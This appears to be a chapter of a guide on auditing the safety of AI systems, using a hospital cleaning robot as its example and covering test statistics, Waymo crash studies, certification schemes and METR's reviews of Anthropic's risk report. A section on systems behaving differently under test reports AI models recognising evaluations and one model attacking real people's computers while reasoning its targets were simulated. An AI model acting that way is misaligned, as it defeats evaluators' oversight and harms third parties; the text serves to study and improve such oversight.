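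The usual way to show that a simulation is accurate is to compare its results with real tests of the same scenario. Suppose a simulation predicts that a robot stops within 0.8 m from full speed on any floor, but in real tests the robot needs 0.8 m on a dry floor and 1.3 m on a wet one. The maker could then use the simulation for dry floors but would have to list wet floors among the simulation's limitations. If engineers adjusted the simulation to match the wet-floor result, they would need new measurements to check it, because a simulation will agree with the data they fitted it to.

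To repeat a simulated test, an auditor needs the scenario files, the versions of the simulator and the robot's software, all the settings, and the random seed, a number that determines the simulation's chance events. The auditor should also ask how many runs the maker made, because a report of 1,000 safe encounters is misleading if the maker ran 10,000 and left out the rest.

### Fault injection

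In fault injection, engineers deliberately cause faults and observe how the robot responds. They might unplug its scanner, delay its camera images by half a second, or cut its power while it is on a ramp. These tests provide the most direct evidence for the claim that a fault won't prevent the robot from stopping, and that the robot meets the fail-safe requirements behind that claim.

The timing of a fault can matter as much as its type. If the scanner fails while the robot is parked, the software has plenty of time to react, but if the scanner fails just before the robot would have detected a person, the software may have almost none. An auditor therefore needs a record of the exact fault, when it began, what the robot was doing, the software version, and the response the engineers had predicted. Without that prediction, the engineers could accept almost any response as correct afterwards.

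Fault injection can mislead because engineers inject the faults they can imagine, and those are often easy to detect. An unplugged scanner, for example, stops sending data. A scanner that froze at a reading of 3.0 m would be more dangerous, because the robot would keep receiving plausible data until it collided with something.

### Track tests and confirmatory tests

A track test uses the real machine, with its real sensors, brakes and delays. The cleaning robot's maker could build a stretch of hospital corridor, pull dummies into the robot's path, and measure the clearance with instruments independent of the robot. To repeat the test, an auditor would need to know the dummy's size, clothing and position, the floor surface, the tyre wear, the speed and the software version.

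The record must also include the runs that the testers discarded. Suppose the robot hits the dummy in 3 of 40 runs, and the test engineer voids all three, saying the dummy was in the wrong place. A report of 37 stops without a collision would be accurate but useless as evidence of safety, because it leaves out every collision. The auditor should look for gaps in the run numbers and ask whether the engineer voided each run before or after seeing the result.

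*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), on cars that park themselves, includes a rule much like the robot's main protocol. The car must stop before the "smallest relevant object" in its path and continue once the path is clear. Testers place the object behind a curve, at the top and foot of a ramp, and in the middle of a parking space, among other positions. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria and can demand more scenarios.

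However, the manufacturer specifies the smallest relevant object, which the regulation defines as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect. If a system couldn't detect toddlers, its manufacturer could specify a larger child, and the standard test would not expose the problem. The authority could still find it by asking for an additional test. A hospital that tests the cleaning robot before buying it should therefore choose the dummies itself.

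The UN rules on automated driving rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to Japan's representative in a March 2026 session report quoted in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems*. Authorities can run their own confirmatory tests to check the manufacturer's evidence. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a proposed explanation of the Regulation would let assessors choose scenarios based on the system's description, design domain and safety case claims. The tests may take place inside the design domain, at its edge or outside it, and may be virtual if the toolchain is capable of them.

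If the authority runs a virtual confirmatory test on the manufacturer's own simulator, the test will reproduce any error in that simulator. Road tests can't be repeated exactly, because nobody can recreate the same traffic. In April 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, the engineering association SAE proposed that confirmatory tests should verify the accuracy of the manufacturer's testing, except for real-world tests that nobody can replicate precisely. SAE's text would also let assessors ask for extra scenarios under agreed protocols. Agreeing on protocols with the manufacturer is practical, because the manufacturer knows how to run the vehicle safely, but it also gives the manufacturer time to prepare.

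The draft global technical regulation uses a "competent and careful human driver" as its benchmark, much as Great Britain's law does. In its comments on the draft, Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, asked for objective criteria for measuring this benchmark. It also asked for independent evaluation, so that a safety case doesn't become a "documentation exercise". Both requests are reasonable. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission was still listing testing issues for the next phase of the UN work in October 2026, including how to generate evidence and test the suitability of a safety case.

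### Supervised operation

The last step before release is to run the system in the real world while a trained person watches and can take over. For several weeks, a minder with a stop button might follow the cleaning robot around two wards. The robot would encounter people nobody had thought to simulate, such as a visitor kneeling to tie a shoelace or a patient pushing a drip stand.

The minder also makes the results harder to interpret. If the minder presses the button while the robot is 1.2 m from a patient, nobody learns whether it would have stopped by itself. The number of interventions is a poor measure of safety because a nervous minder intervenes more often than a relaxed one. The maker could feed the recorded sensor data into a simulation to estimate what would have happened, but the estimate would depend on the simulation's accuracy. Passers-by may also give the robot more room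 because they notice the person following it. A minder who stops paying attention, as the operator in Tempe did, provides no protection.

An auditor can't repeat those weeks on the ward, but can check the hours and places, the software version, the written rule for when to intervene, and the log around each intervention. The auditor may also want to ask who chose the wards, since a maker short of time might prefer quiet ones.

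### How many trials are enough

A robot that fails one stop in 100 has a better than one-in-three chance of passing 100 trials in a row. To see how much a run of successes proves, let p be the probability that the robot fails a stop. Its chance of passing n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

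The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The robot therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a failure to support a claim that it fails fewer than 1 stop in 1,000. At one trial every two minutes, this would take 100 hours. The robot's test record has twenty successful stops on wet flooring, and a robot with that record could still fail one wet stop in seven.

A single failure changes the result considerably:

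| Failures | 95% upper bound after 3,000 trials | Trials needed to support "fewer than 1 in 1,000" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| 1 | 1.6 in 1,000 | About 4,700 |
| 2 | 2.1 in 1,000 | About 6,300 |
| 3 | 2.6 in 1,000 | About 7,800 |

The maker has to fix the number of trials before starting. If it plans 3,000 trials but would extend the test to 4,700 after one failure, a robot that fails 1 in 1,000 stops has nearly an 8% chance of passing at one stage or the other, instead of 5%. An auditor can catch this by comparing the dated test plan with the number of trials in the report.

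The test can also reject a good robot. A robot that fails only 1 stop in 10,000, a tenth of the failure rate the claim allows, still has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 trials. The maker may believe the failure was bad luck, but a worse robot could produce the same result, so the remedy is a longer test.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. Three thousand stops for the same dummy in the same spot are closer to one trial repeated than to 3,000 independent trials. It also assumes that the trials represent the conditions on the ward. If only 30 of the 3,000 trials used a wheelchair, the upper bound on the failure rate for people in wheelchairs would be about 1 in 10.

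The third assumption is that the software stays the same. If engineers fix the cause of a failure, they have a new version and, strictly speaking, must start counting trials again. The maker can argue that a small change leaves the earlier trials valid, but it then needs evidence that the change was small.

### Rare harm and fleet comparisons

The numbers become much larger when the harm is rare. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a US research organisation, applied this calculation to road deaths. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars had a lower rate, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. One death would raise the required distance to roughly 435 million miles.

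Fleets have grown since 2016, when this looked like an argument that road testing could never provide the proof in time. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, reports 170.7 million miles without a human driver through December 2025, and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites the company's announcement that it passed 200 million in February 2026. But the cars' software changed over that period, so it is debatable how far the early miles count as evidence about the current version.

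Researchers get answers sooner by comparing rates of crashes that are more common than fatal ones. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo's own researchers, covered 56.7 million driverless miles. It divided crashes into eleven types and built the human benchmark from police-reported crashes and state mileage data. Human Progress reports that, compared with human drivers in the same areas, Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury-reported crashes at intersections, 92% fewer crashes involving pedestrians and 82% fewer involving cyclists.

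A newer study comes from outside the company, by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by insurers. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) compares about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same places. It reports that Waymo had 68% fewer crashes of the kind a person would normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

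The hardest part was making the human and driverless crash counts comparable. Human drivers fail to report about half of all crashes, whereas driverless-car companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage until 2025. IIHS researchers read the crash reports from all the companies and judged that only 22% of 736 incidents were serious enough for a reasonable person to call the police. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of these. Allowing for chance, the 95% range is roughly 49 to 82, still well below the 200 or so crashes that the human rate implies. Reasonable people might set a different threshold for reporting, but it would have to be very different to remove the gap.

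Other limits matter more for how widely the result applies. Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways during the study period, and 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen there (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Driverless cars also often travel empty, so fewer people can be hurt. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found that the car had no passenger in 52% of driverless crashes, and calculated that this explains about 42% of the apparent difference in how often crashes injure someone. Jang compared the share of crashes that cause injuries, so this doesn't affect the finding that Waymo's cars crash less often.

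Jang also found problems in the federal data that could mislead an auditor of any fleet. Waymo enters "None" as the driver of a driverless car, while its former competitor Cruise entered a remote operator. A researcher who selected "None" to find all the driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 would get 455 from Waymo and one from all other companies combined. Tow-truck records are also an unreliable measure of crash severity, because fleet operators tow cars that can't resume driving themselves, however slight the damage.

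Some critics object that the average human driver in an older car is too easy to beat. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* summarises an insurance study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that also compared Waymo with new cars that have modern driver assistance. Waymo's injury claims were 90% lower than for those cars and 92% lower than for the overall driving population, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) raises the stronger objection that crash rates leave out dangers such as passing school buses or blocking emergency vehicles. A similar study of a cleaning robot would miss the danger if the robot never touched anyone but regularly delayed the defibrillator.

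On this evidence, Waymo's cars crashed considerably less often than human drivers on the streets they used. Nobody can calculate the same rate for its competitors because, according to IIHS, only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. The cleaning robot's maker would lack similar data on human cleaners, since hospitals seldom record how many hours they spend pushing floor scrubbers or how often they bump into patients.

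### Systems that behave differently under test

A fleet study measures how robots behave in ordinary use, whereas the maker usually knows in advance what a planned test will involve. If a certifier always uses the same dummy, engineers may train the robot's detector on pictures of it. They can do this without intending to cheat, by fixing the problems each test reveals. After several rounds, the robot is very good at stopping for that dummy but perhaps no better at stopping for patients.

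Volkswagen deliberately cheated on emissions tests. In 2015 it admitted that software in its diesel cars recognised when they were being tested in a laboratory and fully reduced pollution only then. Researchers at West Virginia University had already measured higher emissions from the cars on ordinary roads. Repeating the laboratory test more carefully would not have revealed the problem, because the cars would have passed every time.

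Some AI models can notice a test without being programmed to. The UK's AI Security Institute warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that help people monitor AI systems are weakening. In one of the institute's pre-release tests, a model considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a report by the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技.

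A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) distinguishes evaluation awareness (recognising a test) from evaluation invariance (behaving the same whether or not the model believes it is being tested). Invariance is what makes test results trustworthy, and cheema criticises the AI company Anthropic for publishing much more about awareness. A developer could measure invariance by giving a model the same task with and without signs that it is a test and comparing the results, although the model may still suspect a test when the signs are absent.

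Until developers can show that a model behaves the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested, good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than bad behaviour. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) examines an incident in which a model under test tried to attack the computer systems of real people unconnected to the test. In recreations of the incident, the model frequently reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The paper recommends that evaluators treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model thinks it is in a simulation.

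The test corridor may be cleaner, brighter and emptier than a ward, so the cleaning robot may perform differently there even though its detector doesn't reason about whether it is in a test. Testers can keep some scenarios secret and vary the rest at random, so that the maker can't prepare for each one. They can also test without notice, for example by having the hospital put a dummy in a corridor on an ordinary day to see whether the robot stops. The hospital would need to keep patients out of the way, which makes the corridor less ordinary. Using a real person instead of a dummy would expose that person to the failure being tested for. A secret scenario also works only once, because the maker will learn about it from the result. As AI models get better at recognising tests, evaluators have to build more convincing ones.

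Field data avoid the problem of staging and accumulate quickly. If each of 1,000 robots stopped for 50 people a day (invented figures), the fleet would make 3,000 stops in less than an hour and a half. But the counts would come from the robots' own logs, and a robot that passed within 0.1 m of a patient in a white gown without detecting anyone would log no failed stop.

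## Carrying out the audit

Stop records leave out the patients a robot failed to detect, so an audit also needs other evidence. The auditor must decide at the start what that evidence should establish. An audit can examine the organisation's management system, the product's safety case or the product's observed behaviour.

| Object of the audit | Question about the cleaning robot | Main evidence | What the auditor could still miss |
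|---|---|---|---|
| Management system | Do engineers repeat safety tests after changing the software? | Procedures, interviews, release records | Everyone follows the procedure, but the stopping distance is too short |
| Safety case | Does the evidence support the claim that the robot stops 0.2 m from a person? | The argument, test reports, recorded doubts | The factory fits different brakes from those in the tests |
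| Observed behaviour | Does the robot stop? | Witnessed tests, logs, independent film | The robot stops today, but the next update introduces a fault |

### Why a certified management system doesn't prove a safe product

The French company PIP filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone, although the certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved its quality system. In the *Schmitt* case of 2017, the EU Court of Justice recorded that the certifier had visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, and had never inspected its business records or ordered tests of the implants. The Court held that the law then in force did not generally require certifiers to make unannounced visits, inspect records or test devices, but that they had to act if evidence suggested that a device might not comply. EU law now requires certifiers to carry out unannounced audits of the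 makers of many medical devices.

PIP deceived its auditors, but an honest company can also have a good management system and a dangerous product. A committee at the robot maker could follow every step of its procedure and still choose a trigger distance of 0.5 m for a robot that needs 0.8 m to stop.

ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for bodies that certify management systems, forbids a certified company to put its certification mark on a product or its packaging. A hospital that sees such a certificate in a brochure can learn something about how the company is managed, but not how well its robot stops.

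The hospital should still care about the management system. Tests on one robot are poor evidence about the next 1,000 unless the factory builds them all alike and the engineers control every update.

### What the main schemes check

| Scheme | Main object | Who checks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286, for Article 17 of the AI Act | Management system | The provider, or a notified body where the law requires one | Presumption of conformity with the requirements it covers |
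| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management system | A certification body | Certificate, normally for three years |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Management system, safety case and behaviour | A public approval authority | Type approval |
| UL 4600 | Safety case | The developer and an independent assessor | Assessment report, but no certificate |
| IEEE CertifAIEd | Ethical properties of a product | An assessor authorised by IEEE | Certificate |

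Article 17 of the AI Act requires a provider to have written policies and procedures for complying with the Act. These must cover, among other things, design, testing, data, risk management, records and the reporting of serious incidents, and assign responsibility for each. EN 18286 sets more detailed requirements for these duties. BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026) lists further subjects that the published standard covers, such as suppliers, changes to AI systems and how nonconformities are handled.

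CEN-CENELEC's October 2025 draft, *prEN 18286* (2025), requires the provider to write its quality-system documents "for an audience of auditors". The provider's test plans must contain numerical limits or other verifiable measures for accepting a result, and must describe the test conditions so that others can reproduce them. An auditor could therefore record a nonconformity if the plan for testing a person detector required only that it perform well on hospital wards.

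The provider chooses limits such as the stopping distance and how often the system may fail to detect a person. The draft defines quality as fulfilling regulatory requirements, and the AI Act sets neither of these limits. The draft also has no separate clause requiring internal audits, and only recommends that management reviews consider the results of internal and external audits.

Under Annex VII of the AI Act, a notified body periodically audits the provider's quality management system and examines the technical documentation, with access to the training and test data where it needs them. If the provider's tests don't satisfy the notified body, it must test the system itself.

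ISO/IEC 42001 applies to any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI. It requires an AI policy, assessments of risk and of the effects on people and society, internal audits and management reviews. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation must state in a "statement of applicability" which it uses and why it omits the others. A hospital should read that statement and the certificate's scope, since the certificate might cover only the maker's customer-service chatbot. According to BSI, a company that has already implemented ISO/IEC 42001 can use a mapping between its management system and the AI Act's obligations.

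The certifiers have their own standard, ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025. It adds AI-specific requirements to those in ISO/IEC 17021-1, including what auditors must know. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a certifier first checks whether the organisation is ready, then audits how its management system works in practice, returns at least once a year, and audits the whole management system again before the certificate expires.

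UN Regulation No. 185 covers all three objects. The manufacturer must submit a safety case and allow confirmatory tests, and UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* adds that it must have an audited safety management system for the full life cycle. Connected Automated Driving specifies that the life cycle includes development, production, deployment and monitoring after deployment. An auditor might pick one near miss reported by a passenger and check whether the report reached an engineer who could change the software.

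The UN is still discussing how to conduct these audits. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in October 2026 the European Commission listed harmonising the audit provisions as a candidate amendment. For an older regulation on automated lane keeping, Germany and the UK proposed that manufacturers show at least every three years that their safety management system still complies, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026). That interval is long for software that might change every month.

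UL 4600 divides assessment between the development team and an independent assessor, though its terms don't make the division clear. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* explains that experts from the development team make the substantive technical judgment in a self-assessment. The independent assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable. The assessor might therefore confirm that the claim about wet floors is linked to a test report, while the maker's own engineers decide whether twenty stops are enough. A hospital that receives only the assessor's signature should ask who decided that the testing was sufficient.

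IEEE CertifAIEd has criteria for transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. The assessor examines a product's ethical risks to decide which criteria apply, then checks the evidence for each. A certificate could assure patients about how the maker protects images from the robot's cameras, but it would not cover how close the robot comes before it stops.

### Planning the audit and gathering evidence

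Suppose a hospital wants to buy 20 cleaning robots and hires an outside auditor to check whether the robots stop for people. The auditor and the hospital first agree that the audit will cover the current model, running software version 2.3, in level corridors, both wet and dry. They exclude cybersecurity, and the report must state this so that nobody assumes the auditor checked it.

They then list the criteria, which include the requirements for stopping 0.2 m from a stationary person, the maker's own procedure for releasing software, and the level of logging in the draft contract. The auditor should fix the criteria before seeing any results. Otherwise, the maker could argue that a stop 0.15 m from a patient was close enough to the requirement.

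The team needs a lead auditor and a machine vision specialist. Each member declares any past work for the maker or its competitors. If the specialist helped design the detector three years ago, the hospital needs someone else, regardless of the specialist's skill.

The team starts with the documents to help it decide where to look. It reads the hazard log, the safety case and the test records, and compares their dates and software versions. It finds that nobody has tested version 2.3 on a wet floor.

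Interviews can reveal whether people follow the documents. Asking "Do you repeat safety tests after an update?" encourages people to say yes. It is better to ask a technician to open the record of the last update and show how the team decided which tests to repeat, and then to ask the release manager separately. If the technician says the decision depends on how busy the test corridor is, the auditor should look for records that confirm this, because one person may be mistaken or have a grievance.

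The auditor also picks a robot from the warehouse, confirms its software version, chooses the floor and the dummies, and watches some tests. A day of testing includes too few stops to establish a low failure rate under the 3/n rule, but it can show whether the testers follow their written method. If they measured to the dummy's body instead of its outstretched foot, every clearance in the maker's files would look larger than it was.

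### How many records to read

The maker also has 10,000 (an illustrative figure) records of stops from robots already in service. A record counts as defective if it shows a late trigger or too little clearance, or lacks the data needed to tell. The auditor can't read them all, but wants to read enough to notice if many are defective.

If 5% of a large set of records are defective, each random pick has a 95% chance of being sound. The chance that n picks are all sound is 0.95ⁿ, and the auditor needs the smallest n that brings this below 5%:

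0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

If 5% of the records are defective, a random sample of 59 gives the auditor a 95% chance of finding at least one defective record. The total number of records hardly matters as long as it is large, so 59 would also be enough for a million records. A rarer defect needs a larger sample. If only 1% of the records were defective, the auditor would have to read 299 for the same chance.

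The calculation holds only if the auditor recognises every defective record. If the auditor overlooks one in five, the chance of catching at least one drops to about 91%, and the sample would have to grow to 74. If all 59 records are sound, the auditor can conclude only that a defect rate of 5% or more is unlikely, so several hundred of the 10,000 could still be defective.

The calculation no longer holds if the company picks the records. A company that knew which 500 were defective could hand over 59 of the other 9,500, and the auditor would have no chance of finding a defect.

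Selection can also mislead the auditor unintentionally. Suppose 400 of the 500 defective records come from night shifts, when the corridor lights are dim, and the maker's day team answers the auditor's request with 59 of its own records. If the day shifts produced 8,000 records, 100 of them (1.25%) are defective. The auditor then has only about a 52% chance of finding a defective record, and nothing in the sample would look odd.

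The auditor should obtain the complete list of record numbers, select some with a random number generator, and ask for those records the same day. The list might be incomplete, so the auditor should compare it with the signed hashes that the robots sent to hospitals. The auditor could also film one corridor for a day and count the people a robot passed, which would reveal any it never detected.

Auditors often add records they have chosen deliberately, such as every stop in which a nurse pressed the emergency button. This is a good way to find problems, but the auditor must report these records separately, because they can't be used to estimate how common a problem is.

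### Writing a finding and following it up

A finding should let someone who was not there check the auditor's reasoning. For the wet-floor test, it might read as follows:

| Part of the finding | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Criterion | Release procedure, step 6: before new software goes on sale, engineers shall repeat every safety test that a change affects |
| Evidence | Version 2.3 raised the wet-floor speed limit from 0.6 to 0.75 m/s. The only record of test T-58, dated 4 March, is for version 2.1. Version 2.3 went on sale on 2 May. The release manager confirmed that nobody had repeated the test |
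| Finding | The maker released version 2.3 without test evidence that it meets requirement R-12, on stopping on wet floors |
| Grade | Major nonconformity |

ISO/IEC 17021-1 defines a nonconformity as major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and as minor otherwise. This one is major because the release procedure is meant to keep untested safety changes off the wards, and it failed to do so.

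The finding is that the maker doesn't know whether the robot stops soon enough, which is reason enough to keep it from running at the new speed around patients. The maker might object that, by its own calculation, the new version stops 0.21 m from a person on a wet floor, which satisfies the requirement. But the margin is only about a centimetre, and a reaction 0.02 s slower would use it up.

The maker can correct the immediate problem by restoring the limit of 0.6 m/s until version 2.3 passes the test. CEN-CENELEC defines corrective action, which goes further, as eliminating the cause of a nonconformity and preventing recurrence. If the release checklist recorded only whether T-58 had ever been passed, the maker should make it record the version too. The draft also requires the provider to find out whether similar nonconformities exist elsewhere, so the maker would have to check its other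 tests and robots.

The auditor should close the finding only after reading the new test record and seeing the revised checklist in use. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a certifier must verify that a major nonconformity has been corrected before it grants a certificate, but may accept a plan to correct a minor one. The hospital can apply the same rule by refusing delivery until the auditor has closed every major finding.

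### Employees as assessors

UL 4600 lets the independent assessor be an employee of the company that wrote the safety case. Mobility Engineering Technology reports that Philip Koopman, the standard's lead technical contributor, encourages companies to use an outside firm instead. Other schemes require an outside assessor. The AI Act requires a notified body to be independent of the provider and of the provider's competitors. ISO/IEC 17021-1 bars certifiers from selling consultancy on management systems.

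An employee has advantages besides early and easy access. The robot maker's own assessor would know which sensor had caused trouble in the last model, and a start-up might be unable to afford months of an outside expert's time. But the employee's salary and promotion depend on a company that wants to sell the robot.

The best-known evidence on this question comes from the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, an aircraft with software called MCAS that could push its nose down. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from a single sensor repeatedly activated MCAS, and two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf.

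In September 2020, the majority staff of the US House transportation committee reported that a Boeing pilot in a 2012 simulator test had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing had not shared this with the FAA. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

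However, the outside reviewers also failed. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development, and the US transportation department's inspector general found that key FAA certification engineers did not know about the change. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently. An outside assessor for the cleaning robot would have the same problem if the maker described the wet-floor speed limit as it was in version 2.1.

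Delegation also has defenders. In January 2020, an official advisory committee judged the FAA's certification system effective, and the FAA's acting head had earlier told the Senate that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees to do all the work itself. Congress kept delegation when it reformed the system that December, but it gave the FAA a say in which employees Boeing may appoint and introduced penalties for managers who interfere with those employees.

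This seems a sensible compromise, although a single case can't show that a full outside review would have caught the fault. The case suggests that an employee can be a useful assessor if somebody outside the company approves the appointment, hears the assessor's doubts directly and knows enough to understand them. UL 4600 does not require a regulator to do any of this. A hospital that accepts an in-house assessment of the robot should at least insist on speaking to the assessor without the sales manager present.

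### Who pays, who may look and who knows enough

An outside auditor can also depend on the company it audits, since that company usually chooses and pays the auditor. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues tested how much this matters at 473 polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Some factories hired their own environmental auditors as usual. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading complied with the limit, and the factories they audited cut pollution.

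The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from changing the source of the auditors' pay. Robot auditors in Europe may also behave differently from pollution auditors in Gujarat. Still, the experiment is better evidence than most on the subject, and hospitals could copy its method by paying into a common fund that assigns auditors to robot makers. EU law has a weaker safeguard in the Machinery Regulation, which forbids notified bodies to base assessors' pay on the number or results of their assessments.

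Companies also have reasons to limit what auditors see. The robot maker's training images, for example, may be its most valuable property. If the auditor examines them under a confidentiality agreement, readers of the audit report have to trust its conclusion without seeing the evidence. The auditor should therefore at least explain in the report how they chose the records and which requests the maker refused.

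Few people understand all three of machine learning, safety engineering and auditing, and many of those who do probably work for the companies that need auditing. The UN's draft regulation partly recognises this problem by setting competence requirements for approval authorities. In January 2026, Switzerland asked whether these requirements also applied to authorities that only receive another country's approval. The UK's representative replied that they applied only to authorities that grant approvals, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs. A country can therefore accept a driverless car without employing anyone able to check the foreign audit.

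In October 2026 the UN also started workshops where experts can compare how they interpret the rules. GlobalAutoRegs lists an association of inspection companies and the carmakers' international association as joint secretaries. Both have the necessary knowledge, but one represents companies that sell audits and the other the carmakers those companies audit.

### METR's review of Anthropic

These difficulties are greater for AI models, which have no physical parts such as brakes to test and whose developers know far more about them than anyone else. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable models, lists several AI companies that have given it access and free use of their models, so it depends to some extent on their cooperation.

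Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which the AI company published in redacted form in August, resembles a safety case. It is built on numbered claims, such as the claim that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It also lists limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. One section is a review of the risk assessment by Anthropic's own model, Claude, and no auditor would accept that review as independent.

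In October, METR published an outside review of the part on misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave as their best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, as Anthropic claimed. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, rather than on the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

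The reviewers had read Anthropic's internal version, which included examples missing from the public one. Those examples led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so an equally expert reader of the public version would have overrated it. But Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on the internal report, not the records behind it. An auditor of the cleaning robot would be in a similar position after reading the maker's frank account of its failed stops without choosing any records to check.

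Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and the reviewers state that they changed none of their conclusions during publication. This is reassuring about the published review, but a veto can still distort the public's overall picture, because people might never hear of a review that a company blocked.

More access would not have fixed the weak methods. The reviewers were not confident that the methods would have detected a higher risk. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous fault, and uses a test that detects such a fault only half the time and never raises a false alarm. A clean result lowers the chance only to about 5%, so even an honest outsider with full access might be unable to give a confident verdict.

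In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published five days before the review, Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a METR team and said that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. It also explained that it can't publish everything because some information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. The October reviewers did not have the new access because METR had engaged them before the announcement.

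METR used much more non-public material for its next review, on the risk that AI will automate research and development. An earlier review by METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The October review concerned a different risk, so comparing it with the November one doesn't show how much the extra access changed the verdict.

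Anthropic could still redact non-public information from the November review, but this time METR had the right to disclose whether the company had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information. A hospital could include the same right for the auditor in its contract with the robot maker, so that the hospital would learn from the audit report if the maker withheld the night-shift records.

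## Keeping the evidence valid after deployment

An audit describes a system as it was when the auditor examined it. The hospital's auditor checked robots running software version 2.3 in level corridors, and the findings become less reliable as the software, the building and people's habits change.

Software updates are the most obvious change, but retraining can be harder to judge. A person detector retrained on new images of wheelchairs might become better at recognising wheelchairs but worse at recognising people on the floor, and nobody could tell this from reading the code. A new site can also undermine the evidence, for instance if the robots move to a children's hospital after being tested only with adult dummies. Parts wear out too. If worn tyres reduced the robot's braking on a dry floor from 1.0 to 0.8 m/s² (illustrative figures), a stop triggered 1.0 m from a patient would leave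 a gap of about 7 cm instead of 20 cm. Porters may also start walking in front of the robot once they learn that it always stops.

Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, describe a gradual change called practical drift. People relax a safeguard slightly to get more work done, nothing bad happens, and the relaxed version becomes normal. Suppose a technician shortens the robot's trigger distance from 1.0 m to 0.95 m so that it stops less often, and later to 0.9 m. The robot still stops without touching anyone, so the change looks harmless, but the safety margin has halved.

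To catch such changes, the maker chooses indicators, sets a threshold for each, collects field data and investigates any breach. It then revises the safety case and decides whether the system needs new approval.

### Choosing indicators and thresholds

UL 4600 uses safety performance indicators to keep safety evidence valid after deployment. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman, 2021) defines an indicator as a measured quantity with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement breaches the threshold, the claim is false and the safety case needs correcting. How smoothly a car takes corners is therefore not a safety performance indicator if no safety claim depends on it. A camera's 1% rate of missed detections is not one either, until someone has worked out how good the camera must be alongside the other sensors.

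Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as collisions. They are hard to dispute, but on a safe system they take a long time to show anything. Leading indicators measure things that tend to come before harm, such as near misses or missed detections by one sensor. They give earlier warning, provided they are connected to the harm. In a report on monitoring automated vehicles in Britain, TRL argues that a single measure based on traffic safety statistics is not enough and that regulators need both kinds of indicator.

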